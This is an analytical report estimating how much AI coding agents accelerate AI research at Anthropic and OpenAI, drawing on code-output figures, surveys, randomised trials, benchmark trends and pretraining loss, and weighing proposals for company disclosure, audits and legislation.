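Researchers now respond to AI by changing how they divide their time. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers choose the best division of time both before and after AI, then

U = [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)).

Nobody outside Anthropic observes g, but M depends on it. The amount of code is coding speed multiplied by coding time, so M equals g times the new share of time spent coding, divided by the old share β. The best new share is β g^(σ−1) / [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β], whose denominator is U^(σ−1). Substituting gives

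M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

For each elasticity, one can now find the g that produces M = 8 and then the uplift. Kwa's results barely move:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

A higher elasticity has two opposite effects. It makes a given coding speed-up more valuable, because code can stand in for other work. But it also means that researchers moved time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the two effects together is

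change in ln U ≈ β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1).

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this, so the bracket is only 0.08 and the effects almost cancel.

This is a coincidence that won't last if code output keeps growing. At M = 20, the same equations give an uplift of 3.4 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 for an elasticity of 2. An analyst would then need to know the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research.

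The eightfold rise helps to estimate the elasticity (σ). If code and other work were perfect complements (σ = 0), researchers could at most double both by moving all their coding time to other work, so M could never exceed 2. At an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require them to code 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5, if the extra code is comparable to the old.

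### What the extra code is worth

That proviso is the weak point, because a model may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without. Their code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise would be 4.4-fold after adjustment, and the uplift would fall to about 2.1.

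Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier. The argument is decent but indirect. Kwa concedes that researchers who work very fast may stop reading their code, which could let it bloat further.

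Some of the code is also less important. AI probably speeds up routine scripts more than code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa modelled this by assuming that important code gets only the cube root of the speed-up on routine code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, the speed-up is 22.6 times for routine code and 2.8 times for important code, and the uplift is 2.49. Other plausible splits give uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66. Also correcting for wordiness lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

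People also use AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If AI makes a tool 25 times as fast to build, building it makes sense as long as it is worth at least a 25th of what the same work would have been worth on core code. But many lines of code at a 25th of the usual value would add little research.

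People may also spend their time poorly. Directing agents is fun, and a researcher may build another dashboard they don't need because it takes an afternoon and works. In the model, that afternoon counts as evidence that dashboards are valuable. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as agents improve.

Kwa's overall estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, and probably more than 2. AI help with other work would raise the uplift. If AI made everything except coding 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.22 instead of 2.83.

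Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa published with the note, finds a doubling plausible but objects to relying so heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the uplift 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about which people the eightfold figure covers. They disagree mainly about the inputs to the calculation, and settling that would take a sample of Anthropic's merged code, with an estimate of what each change was worth.

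### From writing code to shipping it

The best outside evidence on the value of extra code comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common. Developers who adopted interactive agents such as Claude Code wrote 741% more lines of code, opened 65% more pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review), and published only 20% more releases.

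An increase of 741% is a factor of 8.4, almost the same as Anthropic's. Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 2.9, but releases rose by a factor of 1.2. Even with agents that work unsupervised included, releases rose far less than lines. With all generations of tools combined, the factors were 17.3 for lines, 2.8 for commits and 1.3 for releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the attenuation to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the two. At this elasticity, if a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, and the effort stays fixed, unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

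Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 is well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but the two numbers describe different things. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages constant to keep the model tractable. Kwa assumes researchers can spend the time they save on whatever work is slowing them down, so AI can help a lot even when code and other work are poor substitutes. The measured rise in releases is harder to discount, because those developers could also shift their time.

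Releases may still be a poor stand-in for research. A release can contain more or better features than before, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which includes nearly everything an AI researcher writes. An experiment doesn't need a marketing plan or a stable version number, but someone still has to decide what to test and interpret the result, and those steps may be similar bottlenecks.

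The number of new apps grew on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for a similar gap in academic research, using papers from the preprint server arXiv. The number of papers in its artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other fields showed at best a slight acceleration. Authors who were already publishing before 2020 appeared on more papers, but the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The analysis dates from June 2026 and covers open academic work, so it can't rule out faster research inside companies or with newer models.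 But it suggests that scientists' heavy use of AI had not yet produced many more results.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Surveys avoid the problem of valuing code by asking people how much more they achieve. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR instead asked about the value of their work, in three different ways, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

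AI can speed up individual tasks more than it speeds up research overall, because it changes which tasks people do. If a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the speed-up on that task is tenfold, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and done something more useful. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's internal surveys judge speed by how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which could explain part of the fourfold median in the March poll.

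Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier results on misjudged productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

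Those earlier results come from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown itself is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because few studies have measured both for the same people.

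Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it, presumably the ones where AI helped most. METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on the speedup and is changing the design. The method is least reliable for the heaviest AI users, who most resemble researchers at AI companies.

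Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys in its risk assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the survey behind it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

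### Adding computing power

To get from researcher uplift to overall research speed, one has to allow for the computing power that experiments need. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall research speed = U^0.55 × K^0.45,

where K is the factor by which computing power for research has grown. To isolate the contribution of AI, one sets K to 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. The table applies the formula to the other estimates, with half of working time spent on coding throughout.

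| View of the eightfold rise | Multiple of useful code | Uplift | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code as useful as before | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If research results grew only as much as software releases did in the study by Demirer and colleagues, the uplift would be 1.2 and overall speed would rise by about 10%.

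To double overall speed on its own, AI would need to provide an uplift of 3.52. In the simple model, that means 12.4 times as much useful code, or less if AI also helps with other work. Kwa thought Anthropic might reach that uplift within a year.

Computing power has also been growing quickly, by a factor of three a year according to Kwa. By the formula, this alone makes research 1.6 times as fast. If a laboratory's uplift also rose from 1 to 2.83 in the same year, its research would run 2.9 times as fast, and AI would account for only a little over half of the gain (in logarithms). A claim that research has "doubled in speed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure includes new hardware.

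The exponents are a guess, and the formula assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. A researcher with more time can design smaller experiments or catch a bug before an expensive run, but at some point every idea worth testing is already waiting for computing power. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest forms of this bottleneck, though it may still appear later.

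### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview described the acceleration from AI as "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress, and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa's estimate of 1.77 is only loosely compatible with "well short", but it uses code figures from the second quarter. Using the first quarter's 5.8-fold rise instead gives an overall speed of about 1.6. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

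Anthropic's later statements put the acceleration closer to a factor of 2. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said the acceleration was "not yet" that high. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Whether the figure is above or below 2 could matter for policy, because Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold in its safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

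*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two further estimates from system cards: at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than computing power or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's commitment is therefore about capability progress, the last quantity in the chain, which one can measure without counting any code.

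METR did so in its assessment of Anthropic, published in November. Using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, it found that capabilities on well-defined tasks had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

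News coverage conflated the pace of capability progress with the speed of researchers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which readers could easily take to mean that its researchers work twice as fast. If AI did double the pace of capability progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

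Cotra works in the opposite direction from Kwa, starting with a doubling of overall progress and calculating the labour uplift it would require. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods, which let a company get more from the same computing power. If training runs grow at their old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of improvement grows with the square root of labour uplift, so the required uplift is between 4 and 9. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which could push the required uplift to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

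The calculation also works forwards. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress. If AI makes those methods arrive 1.77 times as fast, as Kwa's figures suggest, capabilities improve about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This matches METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, but is below its main one. Both calculations could still be right, because Kwa's data ended in the second quarter of 2026, METR's ran to October, and agents at Anthropic became much more common in between. But Cotra inferred the 10 from a contested doubling, so citing it as independent evidence that agents caused that doubling would be circular.

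Capabilities have also sped up before, when coding agents did very little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself. The earlier acceleration doesn't inflate METR's estimate, because METR's comparison period starts around the same time.

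### Can agents take credit for falling loss?

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on new text is

L = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss, or equivalently its exponential, perplexity, as a common yardstick for AI companies. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the proposal came with the losses of OpenAI's own models.

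*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data, which cover 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, these rates mean that the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

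Loss has an advantage over counts of tokens or agent hours because an agent can't lower it by producing more text, but it misses a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved enormously through later stages of training. The held-out sample is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the published losses may understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with later progress. The tokenizer change can't explain the bend in the curve, which came almost two years later.

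Suppose the bend is real. Researchers often describe loss with a scaling law such as

L = E + A × (aK)^(−α),

where K now stands for training compute, a is how efficiently the training method uses it, and E, A and α are constants. Loss depends only on the product aK. If the product rises 20-fold, the loss is the same whether OpenAI used 20 times as much computing power with the old method or four times as much with a method five times as efficient. In the second case, one would still have to ask how much efficiency people would have gained without agents. If they would have managed a factor of three, agents supplied the remaining factor of 5/3, which is about 17% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

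The bend has a good explanation that doesn't involve agents. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then caught up on computing power in several quick steps. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

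OpenAI's own usage data support this account of the beginning of the bend. In late March, the median researcher used only $14 worth of tokens a day, and until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. OpenAI must have developed the models it released in February and March even earlier, when agents did less, so agents can't have caused much of that first drop.

The later part of the decline is harder to attribute. Agents may well have contributed by October, when they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per workday and OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to find key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. But gw's explanation covers the same months, and OpenAI's computing power was growing throughout. METR found that compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether it did at OpenAI.

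OpenAI could narrow it down by publishing the training compute behind each of the 13 models, or by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing the results. Even that comparison could mislead, because many methods help more in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson gives the invented example of a method that saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A company that bought more processors would then find that its methods had become more efficient, with no new research by people or agents. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, because the scale changes little between measurements.

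## What outsiders can check

Like OpenAI's pretraining losses, usage figures often come without the information needed to interpret them. An outsider with enough access could check a published figure in four ways, each harder to arrange than the one before.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the published totals | data files and definitions | arithmetic errors, odd denominators or weights |
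| Rerun the classifier on other conversations | the prompt, the model and some conversations | vague or biased labels |
| Inspect a sample of the logs | real sessions | labels that fail on the company's own users |
| Audit the log itself | the logging systems and an independent record to compare them with | missing or duplicated sessions |

An automation share can pass the first three checks and still be wrong, for example if the logging software drops every session longer than an hour. To detect this, an auditor would have to start from a separate source, such as billing records or merged code, and check whether the matching sessions appear in the log.

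### What Anthropic releases

Outsiders can do the first check, and much of the second, for the Economic Index because Anthropic posts data files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The files contain aggregates, such as the share of sampled conversations that matched each O*NET task and how those conversations split across the interaction patterns.

Readers can use these files to test Anthropic's choices as well as its arithmetic. For example, they can divide a shared task's conversations among occupations in proportion to employment instead of equally. If three occupations share a task with 900 conversations, and one has eight times as many workers as each of the others, the largest occupation's count rises from 300 to 720.

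Handa and colleagues also published their prompts. Anyone with API access can have Claude label a public collection of chats, ask people to label the same chats, and estimate how often the classifier errs. With those error rates, one can correct a published share:

true share = (published share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, a published automation share of 45% corresponds to a true share of about 43%. But if specificity on Claude's real traffic is only 75%, the true share is 33%. The correction works only if the classifier errs about as often on the public chats as on the private ones, which is doubtful for research because public collections contain few sessions with coding agents. Also, no one can reproduce the results exactly once Anthropic withdraws the model that did the labelling.

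Anthropic withholds the conversations themselves, the total traffic it samples from, and the links between sessions from the same account. Outsiders therefore can't convert shares into volumes or follow users over time.

### What OpenAI releases

OpenAI's reports on its own research are harder to check. In September, it published charts, a few definitions and a short appendix on methods. The company explained who it counts as a researcher, which taxonomy it used and which data points it left out. It didn't publish the classifier's prompt, a comparison with human ratings, the number of researchers or the number of tasks.

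When OpenAI staff posted the report on LessWrong, a reader asked why the success rates in two charts didn't match. The rates differed because one chart showed individual months and the other showed an average from January to July. With only the charts, readers can do little more than spot such apparent inconsistencies.

Because the task counts are missing, readers can't tell whether a ten-point rise in success rate between two months is noise. OpenAI sampled 2% of conversations, and its cut-off allowed points based on as few as 50 sessions. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way if it is based on 50 sessions, and 1.4 points if it is based on 5,000. A ten-point rise could easily be noise in the first case but almost certainly wouldn't be in the second.

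In November, OpenAI reported more measures, including agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers allocate their time, lines of code changed, experiments, and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. More measures allow more cross-checks. For instance, if spending on agents had quadrupled while experiments stayed flat, outsiders would want to know what the agents were doing. But a mistake in the underlying log could affect several measures at once and leave them consistent with one another.

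### Privacy and checking

Developers have a good reason to keep users' transcripts private. People tell chatbots about their health and their employers' plans, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous.

Small groups need protection even in aggregate data. Suppose a company reports that a team of 20 researchers used an average of $700 worth of tokens per person per day in May. One person leaves, and the average for the remaining 19 in June is $500. If nobody else changed their habits, the person who left was using 20 × $700 − 19 × $500, or $4,500 a day. Withholding figures for small groups prevents this calculation, but it also hides small fields such as frontier AI research.

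Privacy is a weaker reason for a company to withhold usage data about its own staff than about its customers. OpenAI could state how many researchers and tasks a chart covers without identifying anyone. It has a stronger case for withholding the researchers' transcripts, though mainly because they would reveal its research.

Companies could allow more checking without publishing transcripts. Outsiders could write the analysis code, have the company run it on the full log and receive only the totals. This would stop the company from choosing the most flattering analysis, but the company would still decide which sessions the full log includes. A few evaluators could instead read a random sample of sessions under a confidentiality agreement. They could check directly whether the sessions were labeled correctly, but the public would have to trust the evaluators.

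### Co-authors and evaluators

Outside co-authors, such as those on OpenAI's Codex paper, add a different kind of assurance because they can demand clearer definitions, choose better statistical methods and refuse to sign a conclusion that the data don't support. They also have their own reputations to protect. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which the Harvard economist David Deming co-wrote, included its classification prompts and tested them against human labels on public chats.

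But nobody on that team read users' messages, so the outside author saw the sessions no more directly than the insiders did. For the Codex paper, OpenAI had a model estimate task length from transcripts, and the same limit would apply if the paper's outside authors saw only the model's output. A co-author with the resulting table could verify the published percentages, but not that the sample was random or that the model had judged the requests sensibly. Co-authors also share credit for a paper, which auditors normally don't.

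METR assessed Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year for one person, which is enough to challenge Anthropic's interpretation of its data but probably not to audit the logs those data came from.

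Readers saw only part of what METR had seen. Under the agreement, as METR describes it, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't know whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

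This access led to at least one criticism that no outsider could have made. Brinsa reports that METR, which had read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, thought the public one would have been more informative if it had put the acceleration at "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

Reviewers with less access can still test a developer's argument. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

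### Estimating effort from public code

Outsiders can study the work itself, without the company's logs, when it is public. OpenAI develops Codex in a public GitHub repository, and Epoch AI used the repository to look for signs that AI was speeding up the engineers.

The analysis covers 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. For each one, Epoch AI had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce exactly the same change alone and without AI. It gave the models the description, the commit messages, line counts for each file and a sample of the changed code. Epoch AI then divided the median estimate equally among the days when the contributor committed code for that change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

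A change that the models estimate at 30 hours, with commits on three days, adds ten hours to each day's total. If the same engineer's other work on one of those days comes to 16 hours, that day's total is 26 hours, more than anyone could do unaided in a day.

Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors out of about 500 accounts. It also excluded six pull requests that brought in code from elsewhere or restored previously merged code. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

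| Quarter | Days with contributions | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more | Number of days at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 3 |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 47 |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 69 |

The headline rise from 2% to 8% in a year has a weak starting point, since the 2% figure is based on two days of data. The jump between late 2025 and early 2026 is much better evidence, because it is based on more days and happened in the same months that code output per person at Anthropic more than doubled.

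The trend is also more reliable than the level. The three models' estimates ranked changes by size in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the medians are twice as high as they should be, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which an engineer could do in a long day without AI. METR found that a similar method came within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but Epoch AI cautions that this validation doesn't apply here because METR's models read full agent transcripts rather than code changes.

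Epoch AI tested some of its choices on 20 random pull requests. Letting the models reason at length changed the median estimate by about 10% and moved one pull request into a different size category. Giving them the full code and file-reading tools as well made almost no further difference. So the result probably doesn't depend on how the models read the code, though all three could still share the same bias.

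Commit dates are another source of error, because an engineer who works on a change for a week and commits everything on Friday can appear to have done 30 hours of work in one day. This happened before coding agents too, so it can't explain the trend unless commit habits changed. Epoch AI's confidence intervals treat every day as independent, but a few prolific people could account for many of the 69 days.

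Even with perfect estimates, the hours would be an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. Codex is also a software product whose repository contains no pretraining experiments, so the analysis supports a claim about engineering at OpenAI rather than about research. The analysis's great advantage is that anyone can download the same code, use the prompt Epoch AI published and dispute the answer.

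### Commits that carry an agent's name

A simpler public measure is the number of commits that agents sign. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as a co-author, and anyone can search public repositories for that line. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 4% of public commits on GitHub. That figure covers only one vendor and is too old to describe the end of 2026.

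Such counts miss a lot of AI-written code. Users can turn the line off, some tools don't add one, and code copied from a chat window usually carries no mark. If only half of all agent-written commits carried a mark, a measured share of 4% would mean a true share of 8%. A vendor could also double the measured share overnight by changing a default setting. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem because Microsoft's data recorded which tools each developer used.

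The marks can also overstate how much agents contribute. A mark shows that an agent took part in a commit, not how much of the work it did, and a one-word correction counts as much as a new program. For AI research, though, the main problem is that frontier companies keep nearly all their training code private, so outsiders can't count the marks in it.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics, several of which go well beyond usage logs. Chan and colleagues rate how hard the data for each metric would be to collect and how sensitive they would be. The table combines those ratings with the paper's recommendations. Chan and colleagues explicitly recommend the four metrics in the row on governments, while the other two rows follow from the sensitivity ratings.

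| Audience | Suitable metrics |
|---|---|
| The public | scores on AI research tasks, comparisons of people with and without AI, compute efficiency, staff surveys, broad categories of researchers' time |
| Governments, in confidence | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their compute, compute's share of research spending |
| Auditors or another small group | defects in AI-written work, what AI systems may do without approval, detailed data on researchers' performance |

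Compute's share of research spending is among the easiest figures to produce, because companies already keep the accounts. If AI replaces labour, the share should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else has a share of 75%. If the price of compute doubles and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 86% with no change in who does the research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the share together with a breakdown of how much compute goes to the company's own agents, to training and to customers.

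The proposal to track defects would help with the earlier dispute between Kwa and Rush about how much of Anthropic's additional code is useful. Under the proposal, a company would take random samples of AI-generated pull requests, analyses and monitoring logs, and record what kind of review each received, which faults appeared later and how serious they were. This would show whether faster output came with more mistakes, though it wouldn't measure the value of code that works but that nobody needs.

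A company would first have to know which parts of its code AI wrote. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard from Cursor, which makes a code editor. If many developers adopted the standard, counts of public commits would also be more reliable.

Most of these metrics would still come from the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data, for instance by running staff surveys that follow a common protocol. Standard protocols would also allow comparisons between companies, which the current figures on agent hours don't.

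### Should reporting be compulsory?

In its September report, OpenAI supported, at least in principle, requiring AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, would have companies publish reports on how they track this progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Companies would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically evaluate them.

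This would improve considerably on voluntary charts, but the public might still see very little. A company could report how it tracks its progress without including the measurements, and the assessors' findings would go to CAISI. The blueprint would also have federal law override state laws on the same risks, so a weak federal law could result in less disclosure than states might otherwise have required.

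The usual objection to disclosure is that it would help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The concern is reasonable for details of training methods or for how a company divides its compute, which can reveal where it expects its next gains. Combining companies' data into an industry total, as Chan and colleagues suggest, helps only partly, because if three companies report a combined figure, each can subtract its own and learn the total for the other two.

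Security is a stronger reason to withhold some metrics than others. A list of the systems that agents can change without approval would help an attacker, but the number of tasks behind a success rate would be of no use to one and would reveal little to competitors.

Companies could publish task counts and spending shares from existing records, but tracking defects or researchers' time would require new software, and staff may object to having their screens monitored. Audits add more work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against the auditing and data-sharing requirements in one federal proposal.

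Legislators might also require companies to report the wrong measures. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says the present arrangement relies mainly on faith in the laboratories, but opposes imposing safety standards for now because policymakers may not be able to design good ones. Disclosure is less demanding than a safety standard, but a law that required companies to report lines of code, for example, could keep a poor measure in place for years.

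*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, makes a related criticism. It argues that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, assessors can't apply CAISI's measurement methods until CAISI has developed them, and OpenAI itself says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

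### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, probably comes closest. As Chan and colleagues note, large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They must also give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of that risk. A company could do both without calculating the share of its research that AI does. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but this input to research doesn't show how much of the work AI does.

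The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create broader duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to committee. Its sponsors have since revised it, and it has not become law. The July text would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they decide whether to use a model internally. It doesn't require the framework to include a measure of research automation.

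The bill would also require an annual outside audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework. If that framework included a threshold for research acceleration, as Anthropic's commitments do, the auditor might have to examine the evidence behind the company's estimate. But the July text gave companies little reason to include such a threshold, because rapid research progress did not by itself count as a catastrophic risk. The text defined catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

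The draft Great American AI Act takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its main requirements include a public framework that covers internal use and a transparency report for each new model, with details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. These requirements cover risks and models at the time of release, but research automation happens continuously and often involves unreleased models.

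Audits would help only if the auditors were independent. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, although the developer may pay for the audit. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the audit industry remains independent of AI companies. Even an independent auditor might check only whether a company had followed its written procedures, not whether its usage logs were complete.

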